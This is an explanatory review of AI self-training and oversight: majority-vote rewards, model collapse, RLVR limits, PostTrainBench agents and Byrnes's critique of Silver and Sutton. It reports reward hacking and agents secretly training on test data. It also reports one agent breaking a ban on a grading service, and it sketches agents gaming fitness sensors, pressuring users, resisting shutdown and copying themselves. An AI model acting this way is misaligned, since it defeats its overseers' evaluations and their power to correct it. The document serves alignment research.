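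Suppose training makes a single sample as accurate as the vote, and the model then votes again. Over four rounds, an accuracy of 0.6 rises to 0.648, 0.716, 0.803 and then 0.899, while an accuracy of 0.4 falls to 0.101. If a test contained equal numbers of both kinds of question, the model's average score would stay at 50% while its answers became much more consistent.

Putting a model's average accuracy into this formula would be a mistake. All the samples come from the same parameters, so a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half averages 60%. Voting raises the first half to 97.2% and lowers the second to 21.6%, so the average drops to 59.4%, whereas putting 60% into the formula gives 64.8%.

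Training adds another way for errors to reinforce each other, since every question changes the same parameters. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) attributes the success or failure of majority-vote rewards to whether their errors share a component across a batch of questions. The effects of wrong votes should largely cancel if they push the parameters in unrelated directions, but add up if they push the same way. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes training on a single question as a race between the leading answers, in which chance affects which answer wins and a wrong one can become locked in.

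### Collapse when agreement is the reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) tested what happens when training by voting continues for a long time on large sets of questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same voting reward as Zuo and colleagues, using 32 answers per question. For comparison, they ran the same training with true answers, and tested both resulting models on competition problems outside the training sets.

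Early in training, training with votes worked about as well as training with true answers. At its best, the vote-trained model was roughly twice as accurate as the base model. On two of the three training sets, it matched the peak performance of the model trained with true answers. On the hardest set, DAPO, a collection of 17,398 problems, it reached 75% of that model's final performance.

After 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, accuracy began to fall, and it later collapsed as the reward rose sharply. A model trained with true answers kept improving slowly. The collapsed model wrote a string of nearly random tokens and then gave the same final answer to almost every question. This is reward hacking, because a model that always gives the same answer always matches the majority vote. It is also hard to escape, because when all 32 answers match, the model has nothing to learn from.

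*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found the same rise and fall in every setting it tested. The number of questions appears to matter a great deal. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when training on the 30 questions of one mathematics examination, and *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training was stable on up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking on 512 or more. It attributes the difference to coupling between questions, meaning that learning an answer to one question also makes that answer slightly more likely on others. Removing this shared effect eliminated the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Good results from voting on a short examination, such as those of Zuo and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence that the method would work at a large scale.

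Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak. True answers to 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, were enough to find it.
- They took the votes once, from the original model, and never updated them. Training became stable and the results were about as good.
- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse, and performance came close to that of training on all of DAPO with true answers. Strong agreement among the original model's answers was enough to identify the easy problems, so this needed no labels.

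The fixed-vote result is hard to reconcile with Zuo and colleagues' finding that fresh votes keep improving the labels. Fresh votes may help more when a model's initial votes are bad, but neither experiment settles this.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes another remedy, which blocks updates on the text of the final answer so that only the reasoning before it receives credit. The paper offers a proof that this prevents the collapse into one shared answer. But the reward still comes from the vote, so the method cannot detect when a popular answer is wrong.

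### Model collapse

*Model collapse* is a different problem, which arises when each generation of a model trains on text that the previous generation wrote. It can happen even when no one rewards the wrong thing. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which builds on work by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

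When each model learns only from text written by the previous one, rare things disappear first. Suppose one word in 10,000 of human text is a certain dialect word, and a model writes 10,000 words for its successor. If it draws each word independently, there is a 37% chance that the dialect word never appears, in which case neither the successor nor any later generation can learn it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the equivalent result for a bell curve, whose variance shrinks towards zero if each new curve is fitted only to samples from the last one. With 100 samples per generation, the standard estimate of the variance falls by an average of 1% each time, leaving less than 1% of the original variance on average after 500 generations.

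*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that this assumes developers throw away the original data. In its experiments, keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it prevented collapse. This makes sense because the dialect word then stays in the training set permanently.

Keeping the original data doesn't remove every problem, however. If each generation adds as much synthetic text as there was human text at the start, the human share falls to a half after one generation, a third after two and a tenth after nine. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that adding this much synthetic data can produce a worse model than training on the real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites work arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability depends on a high enough proportion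 of real data.

Some of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means, as *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* points out. In one sense, a model avoids collapse if its errors stop growing, even if it remains permanently worse than a model trained on human text. In another sense, being permanently worse counts as collapse. The case that keeping the original data prevents collapse is strong for the first sense and much weaker for the second.

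Model collapse is also less of a threat to the methods described earlier, because they select among outputs before training on them. Song and colleagues cite work in which a reliable verifier prevented collapse. Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far the findings on model collapse apply to reinforcement learning.

### New abilities or existing ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

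Most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem on 2% of single attempts therefore has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew to tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In another experiment,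 the share of training questions solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, but the trained model can solve only the first.

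Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They also found that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions. They conclude that the base model limits what this training can achieve. But they tested only the training methods of the time, and suggest that longer training or many turns of interaction with an environment might go further.

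### Gains from random rewards

A stranger result also supports the view that training brings out existing abilities. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have come from the model or the training algorithm.

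Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in the algorithm that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the upper limit of 1.08, but penalties stop pushing it down once it falls below 0.72. Random rewards and penalties therefore don't cancel, and the model drifts towards what it already does most often. For this model, that included reasoning in computer code, which seems to help it with mathematics.

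*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Random rewards helped Llama and OLMo models only slightly or made them worse, and the gains largely vanished on a 2025 examination. A third explanation is that strong models benefit from random rewards whatever their family. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping.

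Whatever the cause, this result weakens some of the evidence for self-improvement. Zuo and colleagues reported a gain of 36.7 points from voting with the same model on the same benchmark. The set-ups differ, so subtracting 21.4 from 36.7 would not isolate the effect of voting, but a good part of the gain may have had little to do with the votes. Shafayat and colleagues also used this model throughout. Experiments on self-improvement should therefore include a random-reward control and a benchmark newer than the model.

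### Evidence from 2026

Several results support Yue and colleagues. *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and found that pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, though with only 30 problems, that fall is a single problem. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internals and concluded that training changed their final outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models were clearly better at recalling facts when given up to 64 attempts, but that their advantage shrank as the number approached 256. It concludes that training mostly makes it easier for models to recall facts they already store.

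Other results point to new abilities:

- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed to solve in its initial test, and found that some became solvable during training. Luck may explain part of this. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and may then succeed on a second test without any training. A better piece of evidence comes from training only on problems where eight attempts had all failed, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.
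- *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information over many steps. The trained model did better with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts may be too few to settle the matter, since the base models that Yue and colleagues tested caught up only at tens or hundreds of attempts.
- *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also studied tasks with many turns. Trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, with several training algorithms and model families.
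- *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) rewarded a model for each correct step instead of only for the finished answer. The model went from producing the desired behaviour about 0.5% of the time to almost 50%, while rewards for the final answer alone had failed. But a base model with a 0.5% chance would produce the behaviour at least once in 256 attempts about 72% of the time, so Yue and colleagues could still count it as an existing ability.

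Both sides could be right if, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues, training improves small steps that a model can already do and thereby builds long solutions that the base model did not produce. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will complete all ten about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model will succeed about 35% of the time. Training has only made existing abilities more reliable, but the complete solution is new for practical purposes.

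*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) explains the conflicting measurements in another way. Models learn to solve some hard problems but forget how to solve some easy ones. When the forgetting is severe, pass@k can fall despite these gains.

Yue and colleagues' result therefore seems reliable for the kind of training they examined, in which a model answers a mathematics or programming question in a single response. It is weaker evidence for a general limit on reinforcement learning. The best evidence against such a limit comes from tasks with many steps, where the environment responds to the model's actions.

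### Signals that lift the limits

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that when a reward is less independent of the model, the gains depend more on the base model, the choice of tasks and flaws that the model can exploit. A signal's independence seems to matter more than whether it comes from a person. Python is useful because it doesn't misread a clock time the way the model does. Human judgement can be less useful if the judges like the warm openings that the model has already learned to write.

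A missing fact has to come from a source that contains it, such as new text or a search tool. To correct a popular wrong answer, the model needs a check that doesn't depend on its own votes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) substantially reduced collapse by using true answers where the vote was wrong. This suggests that a developer might need labels for only some questions, though the experiment used the true answers to identify those questions.

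A stronger model can also help, though the developer of the most capable model has no stronger one to use. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than its base model however many attempts each was given, which reinforcement learning had not achieved. Song and colleagues found that the generation-verification gap grew when the judge was more capable and shrank when the model being judged was more capable. With a weaker judge, there was sometimes no gap.

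Program tests, proof checkers and responses from an environment don't have this problem, because they don't need to be more capable than the model to be reliable. They can provide feedback on large numbers of answers without a person judging each one, but only for tasks where somebody has already defined success in a form that a computer can check.

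## The argument for removing human priors from alignment methods

Alignment tasks often lack such a definition. To align a model is to get it to act as people intend, for example by being honest and declining to help with crimes, and no program can check an answer for fairness the way it checks a clock time. Some researchers still want alignment methods to contain less human input, and STaPLe's developers cite the Bitter Lesson in support. They give the point only a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

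1. Methods that depend on built-in human knowledge help at first but reach a plateau, while methods that exploit growing computation keep improving.
2. Alignment by hand-written rules and human labels depends on human knowledge in the same sense.
3. Models can supply an adequate substitute for the supervision that people now provide.
4. Alignment methods should therefore rely less on human priors.

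The argument depends largely on the words "in the same sense". Sutton was writing about what researchers knew about playing chess or recognising speech. If a preference for one answer over another is a different kind of thing from this knowledge, the history he describes is weak evidence about preferences.

### Does built-in knowledge reach a plateau?

Sutton's four cases support the first premise, but he picked them himself. Recent work on automated training lets us examine the premise more closely, because researchers have added human know-how to both weaker and stronger models and measured the gain.

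The work uses *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built to find out whether models can train other models. An agent here is a language model that can run commands, write programs and search the web. It receives a small base model, a test on which to improve it, and ten hours on one graphics processor, but no starter code or training data. Four base models and seven tests make 28 combinations. The tests cover mathematics, science, programming, health advice, creative writing and function calling, which means writing exact commands for other software.

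To get an overall score, Rank and colleagues average each test over the four base models and weight test i in proportion to

1 / (score of the developers' own tuned models − score of the base models).

The gap is 83.5 points for function calling and 27.5 for the AIME mathematics exam, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on function calling. Base models with no further training score 7.5 overall, and their developers' instruction-tuned versions score 51.1.

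*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was given the practices of experienced engineers as written instructions and scripts. The agent must look at how the test presents its questions before building a dataset, and try a small training run before a large one. After each evaluation, it must sample 15 outputs and decide whether the main failures come from the data, the training or the prompt format. It must also keep a log and use one fixed training program. With this package, the score of an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 12.13 to 19.58.

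That gain is consistent with Sutton's view that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. On his account, stronger agents without the package should overtake weaker ones with it, and they have. The best AutoTrainess score was 26.94, with GPT-5.4. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists newer agents without any such package at about 33 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the newer models also learned from more human writing, some of it presumably about how to train models, so their higher scores don't clearly show that computation beat human knowledge.

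A better test is whether the same package helps a stronger agent less. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 with the AutoTrainess instructions, so the result can be roughly compared with GPT-5.5's official score. *TrainExplorer* adds a different kind of human knowledge: a library of over 300 research papers on training, and a rule that the agent changes only one component per experiment.

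| Agent | Human knowledge added | Score without | Score with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoTrainess instructions | 12.13 | 19.58 | 7.45 |
| GPT-5.4, in the same agent software | AutoTrainess instructions | 19.71 | 23.35 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5.5 | AutoTrainess instructions | 27.23 | 27.80 | 0.57 |
| GLM-5.2 | Library of papers and one-change rule | 31.70 | 39.02 | 7.32 |

The first three rows look like a plateau, but the evidence is fairly weak. Rank and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.8 to 4.5 points across repeated runs of one agent, and the conditions in the GPT-5.5 comparison differed. Gao and colleagues used a less powerful processor than the official runs did, which may hide part of the gain, and downloaded useful datasets in advance, which may inflate it.

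The last row suggests the opposite, since GLM-5.2 started far higher and still gained over 7 points. *TrainExplorer* also seems to make better use of extra time. On AIME, two rival agents stopped improving after five hours, while *TrainExplorer* rose from 13.3% to 33.3% between the fifth hour and the tenth. In the formula a + b log₁₀ C, its human-designed structure may raise both a, the head start, and b, the gain from more computation. This is one small test, but it fits the distinction that Sutton's concession allows between fixed instructions, which lose their value once a model knows what they contain, and procedures that make experiments more informative, which may keep their value for much longer.

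So the first premise is plausible for detailed know-how but doubtful for human priors in general. The tests in this benchmark also mostly measure skill, and a plateau in teaching a model to call functions would not show that teaching it to be honest also plateaus.

### Is a preference label knowledge or part of the goal?

People who want fewer rules and labels have three good complaints. First, labeling takes a lot of human time. If each of the 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness in Constitutional AI took one minute, together they took about 2,250 hours. Second, people who write fixed rules fail to foresee some cases. The developers of both Constitutional AI and Dromedary had to write new text after seeing what their models did. Third, human judges make mistakes on hard tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) records the worry that a highly capable model could write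 subtly malicious code that people would fail to notice. A label approving such code would be worse than no label.

These complaints show that labels can be costly and wrong. Whether labels are also *knowledge* of the kind Sutton warned against depends on what goes into them. A person who compares two answers has to predict what each would lead to and decide how much those outcomes matter. One way to write this is

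value of answer y = Σ P(o | y) · V(o),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes o, P is the probability of an outcome if someone acts on the answer, and V is how good that outcome would be.

Suppose a contractor is comparing two answers that recommend different drugs. The contractor believes that drug A cures 80% of patients and drug B cures 60%, but that A leaves everyone with lasting fatigue. If a cure is worth 100 points and the fatigue subtracts 10, the answer recommending A scores 70 and the other scores 60, so the contractor labels the first answer as better. If a trial then finds that A cures only 65%, its score drops to 55, and the label was wrong. But a patient might think the fatigue should subtract 30 points. Even with the contractor's original cure rates, A would then score 50 and B would be better, and no trial can determine whether 10 or 30 is right.

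The cure rates are knowledge about how to reach a goal, while the weight given to fatigue is part of the goal. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's developers did without human beliefs about which moves lead to a win, which correspond to P, but kept the human rule for what counts as a win, which corresponds to V. In his essay, Sutton argues for replacing people's estimates of P. He gives no reason to replace V, because everyone agreed on V from the start in all four of his cases.

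A preference label mixes taste with judgments of fact and doesn't record how much of each it contains. A contractor who ranks the full answer to the train question above the bare one is mostly expressing taste. Ranking 16:15 above 16:35 is a matter of fact, and a program could do it. Ranking the chatty answer first because its warm tone made the wrong time easy to miss is an error. The second premise is therefore true of some labels, false of others and partly true of many.

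Someone might reply that labels are also a poor guide to V, and Ren and colleagues collect arguments for this view. People's choices can reflect misinformation, and people can regret them the next day. Their stated preferences change with the wording of the question, and some preferences are malicious. Nobody can compute the preferences people would have if fully informed, though these seem like a better guide. Labels also tend to cover commercial tasks such as summarising and writing code, so a model trained on them may fit business needs more than anyone's values.

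All of this seems right, but it supports collecting better evidence about what people want, for example by asking them about outcomes and leaving the predictions to experiments. Silver and Sutton propose something close to this, with rewards based on measured consequences and users adjusting how the measurements combine. A model's guess at V could also replace many labels, but the guess would still come from human text, and checking how good it was would require human answers.

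### Can models supply the signal?

Where a verifier exists, the third premise is well supported. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Absolute Zero both improved without anyone grading their outputs. PostTrainBench also supports the premise, since nobody helps the agents during a run. On function calling, which the benchmark scores by exact match, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average from 1.5% to 75.9%. In one case GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own tuned version scored 67%. Google's engineers had a harder job because they were building a general assistant, but 89% is still impressive for ten hours on one processor.

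A verifier isn't enough, however. AIME answers are just as easy to check, yet Opus 4.6 reached only 5.0% on AIME because small base models rarely solve such problems, so there are few correct solutions to reinforce.

Creative writing has no verifier, and Opus 4.6 raised the writing score from 1.3 to only 7.8, compared with 70.2 for the developers' tuned models. Newer agents do much better, and *TrainExplorer* reports 36.7 for one running on Kimi K3. Gao and colleagues found that large gains in writing often depend on distillation from a bigger model. In their tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a bigger teacher in 10 of its 28 runs, six of them on the writing and health tests. Such a teacher has usually had a good deal of human preference training, so it passes on human judgements indirectly. Another model, GPT-5-mini, grades both tests, so a higher score primarily means that GPT-5-mini rated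 the answers more highly.

Even with a verifier, the score alone can mislead. Rank and colleagues had a model inspect each run for cheating, and it flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs. In one, the agent had copied test problems into the training data and changed the function names, which disguised the copying. An agent running on MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times. A model that has memorised the answers gets the same score as one that has learned the subject, so people had to write a separate rule against training on the test.

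Rank and colleagues also had to forbid agents from generating training data with a paid service provided only for grading. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged this ban in its reasoning about two and a half hours into a run, then broke it around the seventh hour. They think the instruction had probably dropped out of the text the model could see. Opus 4.6 was the best agent in their comparison and also had the most flags, so better models may not need fewer such rules. But agent and flag counts varied a lot, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second, had no flags.

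Gao and colleagues provide a more direct comparison of an automatic signal with a human prior. They collected recordings of strong agents training models and used them to teach a weaker agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to do the same. One filter kept a recording only if the trained model had improved on its test. Another removed recordings with bad habits that the team had identified, such as trying one training recipe after another without looking at any failures. On a shorter version of the benchmark, where matching the developers' tuned models scores 100, the results were:

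- 26.13 with only the filter for improvement
- 30.66 with only the filter for bad habits
- 53.29 with both

The untrained agent scored 5.80. A computer could measure improvement, but the agent learned less than half as much from that signal alone as it did with the team's judgement added. These tests are small, covering 12 combinations of model and task, and the difference may shrink with more recordings.

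For open-ended alignment tasks, the available substitutes are too weak to support the third premise. STaPLe still requires reference answers, and a model that judges its own work tends to reinforce its most common mistakes.

The argument gives developers good reason to stop supplying worked solutions and factual judgments where an independent check can replace them. It gives no comparable reason to stop asking people which outcomes they want, so it supports a narrower conclusion than "rely less on human priors".

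### Aligning a model through its training data

The same essay has inspired quite different advice, such as aligning a model during pretraining by writing the text it learns from.

The argument starts with ordinary training text, which is full of human deceit, prejudice and selfishness that a base model learns to imitate. Later training makes such behaviour less likely but doesn't remove it, so a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards) can bring it back. If a model instead wrote the whole pretraining set, and followed every question in it with a helpful answer, a base model trained on this text would answer questions without fine-tuning. If every character in the text also cared above all about the well-being of humanity, the trained model would hardly be able to imitate anyone who didn't.

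In this simplest version, the model could not understand the people it was supposed to help, because its training text would contain no realistic human beings. The proposal therefore uses text that contains both ordinary people, with all their faults, and AI characters who always act well. Markers show where an AI character is speaking or thinking, and whenever a person behaves badly, an AI character comments on what is wrong with the behavior. When people use the finished model, the software keeps its output inside the AI markers.

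This method fits Sutton's bitter lesson because it uses one very large dataset and one simple learning algorithm instead of several stages of training, each with its own tricks. It has no learned reward model to exploit. Models could write most of the text, so the method would improve as computation got cheaper.

It would also contain far more human specification than a constitution does. Somebody has to decide how a good AI character behaves when people's interests conflict, and those decisions would shape every page. Brooks would probably say that this again hides the human contribution, by moving it from labels to training text. The text would also be hard to inspect. Olmo 3's pretraining data came to 5.9 trillion tokens, which would take one person over 30,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. Models would have to do nearly all the checking, and a bad habit in the model that wrote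 the text could appear throughout it. The proposal has not been tested experimentally, so it is unclear whether the markers would withstand a determined jailbreak.

### Working on problems that scale will not solve

Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should focus on safety properties that don't improve as models become more capable, and leave the rest to others. They use the term *safetywashing* for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

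To tell the two kinds of property apart, they took 26 chat models and 27 base models and proceeded as follows:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and medical knowledge, and rescaled every benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They combined the 12 scores into one capability score, Σ vⱼBᵢⱼ, where Bᵢⱼ is model i's score on benchmark j. The weights vⱼ are the first principal component, the combination along which the models differ most. For chat models, it captured 70.8% of all the variation.
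3. They scored the models on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher score always means safer.
4. They calculated Spearman's correlation between the two sets of scores, which compares rankings only. With n models and no ties, it is 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

If five models rank the same on both scores except that two neighbours swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 90%. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

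| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognising moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Avoiding bias in ambiguous questions | BBQ | −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
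| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The correlation in the last row is nearly inevitable, since a model that knows more biology will know more dangerous biology. The sycophancy result is more interesting, because the more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

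*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a short companion post by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), sums up the advice as "Focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale." Their ideal is a training technique that ties a safety property to capability, so that the property improves with every larger model from then on. This advice is about which problems to choose and doesn't call for removing human priors. A developer who followed it might well spend more on human labels, for example to teach a model not to flatter.

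The case against labels would be stronger if scale alone produced answers people like. The high correlation for human preferences can't show this, because all the chat models had already been fine-tuned. Base models provide better evidence, since their correlation on MT-Bench was 64.2% and some of the best of them beat many chat models. However, base models also learn from human text.

Readers of the post raised some fair objections to the method. One reader, nostalgebraist, asked about the slope, or how much a safety score rises with capability, which a ranking ignores. If three models score 70.1, 70.2 and 70.3 on a safety test in order of capability, the correlation is 100%, even though scale has barely improved the score. A targeted method that raised the score to 80 would clearly do more. The post's first author, adamk, agreed that discussing how much scores vary between models would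 have made the post clearer.

Another reader, shash42, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training. Suppose capability has no effect on some property, but three successive models had one, two and three months of training aimed at it. The correlation would again be 100%, and a researcher who concluded that greater capability was solving the problem would stop the work responsible for the improvement. Someone could also get a lower correlation by choosing convenient models. adamk accepted that the correlations don't establish a cause and depend on the models chosen, and suggested comparing only models trained with similar techniques. He defended the correlations as a starting point for learning which safety problems will persist.

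The correlations can also change. The post says TruthfulQA had tracked capability less closely among weaker models, and predicts that sycophancy might follow the same pattern. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so anyone choosing a research problem now would need to repeat the measurements.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of models. Ren and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy, and with a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the other measure had a 20.1% correlation. A researcher who looked only at the Brier score would have wrongly concluded that scale solves calibration. Alignment measures may mislead in a similar way. MT-Bench consists of 80 ordinary conversations, and a model could keep improving on them while still failing in the rare, serious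 cases that worry safety researchers.

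## The argument that human oversight remains needed

Somebody has to look for the rare, serious failures that a benchmark misses, and act on what they find. Defenders of human oversight think people must keep this job even if models take over the rest of training. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No signal that a model can generate alone determines what people want.
2. Optimisation exploits the errors in any signal that stands in for what people want.
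3. A model cannot reliably detect that its own standard is mistaken.
4. People must therefore keep some power to inspect a model and correct it.

The patient who weighs a cure against lasting fatigue is an example of the first premise. A model can guess the right balance, but only the patient can confirm that the guess is right.

Plenty of evidence supports the second. Models that trained on their own majority votes ended up giving the same answer to almost every question, and some agents on PostTrainBench trained models on the test that would be used to evaluate them. In 2026, AI agents also went beyond what they were authorised to do while trying to score well on evaluations.

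The third premise needs more careful treatment. A model that overrates long answers will probably overrate them again when it checks its own grades, so it needs an independent check. A fixed test or a different model could provide one, but people still have to decide what the check should look for, including whether long answers are a fault at all.

### Overseeing a model without labelling its data

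The conclusion that human oversight remains needed is much weaker than the claim that people must label the training data. Absolute Zero used no human labels, but its developers still read the model's reasoning and found some of it worrying. A company could also buy a hundred thousand labels and release the model without examining it.

Sutton's warning about built-in knowledge applies to oversight only indirectly. The power to halt a training run adds nothing to what a model knows and doesn't complicate the learning method. In the formula a + b log₁₀ C, it changes neither a (the head start) nor b (the gain from computation) until somebody uses it. But an overseer who rejects good strategies because they look strange would lower b. Silver and Sutton make the same complaint about experts who rate an action before anyone has seen its effects.

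Their alternative keeps people involved but has them judge results instead of plans. For example, a person who has eaten a cake reports whether it was tasty, so no expert has to judge the recipe in advance. Their sketch of such a system has two levels.

### A reward with two levels

Suppose a user asks an assistant to improve their fitness. At the lower level, the assistant learns which advice produces the best measurements from the user's devices. Silver and Sutton suggest heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. They would let a neural network combine these, but a weighted sum shows the idea:

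reward = w₁ · steps + w₂ · sleep + w₃ · heart,

where each measurement runs from 0 to 10 and a higher number is better. The weights start at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the assistant is considering two plans:

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Heart | Reward with first weights | Reward with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run before dawn | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Walk at lunch and go to bed earlier | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.2 | 6.8 |

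The assistant recommends running before dawn. After two weeks the user is exhausted and reports low satisfaction. The upper level uses this report to adjust the weights, say to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the lunchtime walk now gets the higher reward.

Let π_w be the behaviour that earns the most reward under weights w, and let F(π_w) be the satisfaction the user reports with that behaviour. The upper level searches for the weights that maximise F(π_w). The lower level may learn from thousands of measurements between reports, so a little human feedback can direct a lot of automatic learning.

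Silver and Sutton also see this as a safety benefit. If someone asked a system for paperclips and it began to turn the whole world into them, signs of human concern would change its reward before it went too far. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when someone starts gaming those goals, and add that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

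Sutton, whose essay others cite to argue for less human input, has co-written a proposal that gives people the final say through their feedback. Experts would no longer rate actions, but people could still correct the standard used to judge them, which is roughly what supporters of oversight want. Users would also have to keep giving feedback, because their aims and circumstances change.

### Byrnes's objections

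Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that future AI will learn mainly from experience, but he thinks their plan for controlling it would fail (*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, 2025).

His first objection is that every measurement can be gamed. An agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker. If it also got the user to bed earlier, the measurements in the example above could be 10, 8 and 3. The reward would be 8.2 with the first weights and 7.6 with the adjusted ones, so this plan would beat both honest plans with either set of weights. A more powerful agent might force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off.

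The upper level is meant to deal with such cases by changing the weights. Byrnes replies that this doesn't help if every available reward leads to bad behaviour, and he calls the range of choices a "100-dimensional snake pit". In the example, the lunchtime walk scores higher than the paint shaker only if the heart measurement has more than twice the weight of steps. But a reward that depends heavily on heart rate would favour giving the user a drug that slows the heart.

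Silver and Sutton could answer that a user who finds the tracker on a paint shaker will complain, and that the complaint will change the reward. This works if the user finds out in time and the agent can't interfere with the complaint. Byrnes doubts that either condition would hold for a highly capable agent. It could hide what it was doing, or pressure the user to report satisfaction, since that report also affects its reward.

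Byrnes makes the same point about how developers work today. They train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change the reward and try again. He expects this to keep working for some time and to produce impressive products, but to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle to prepare for.

Another of Byrnes's objections would apply even to a perfect reward. Agents of this kind choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Normally a bad result corrects the estimate. But if an agent copied itself to another computer or rewrote its own reward even once, the correction would come too late. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would be rewarding, but they act on their learned judgement instead.

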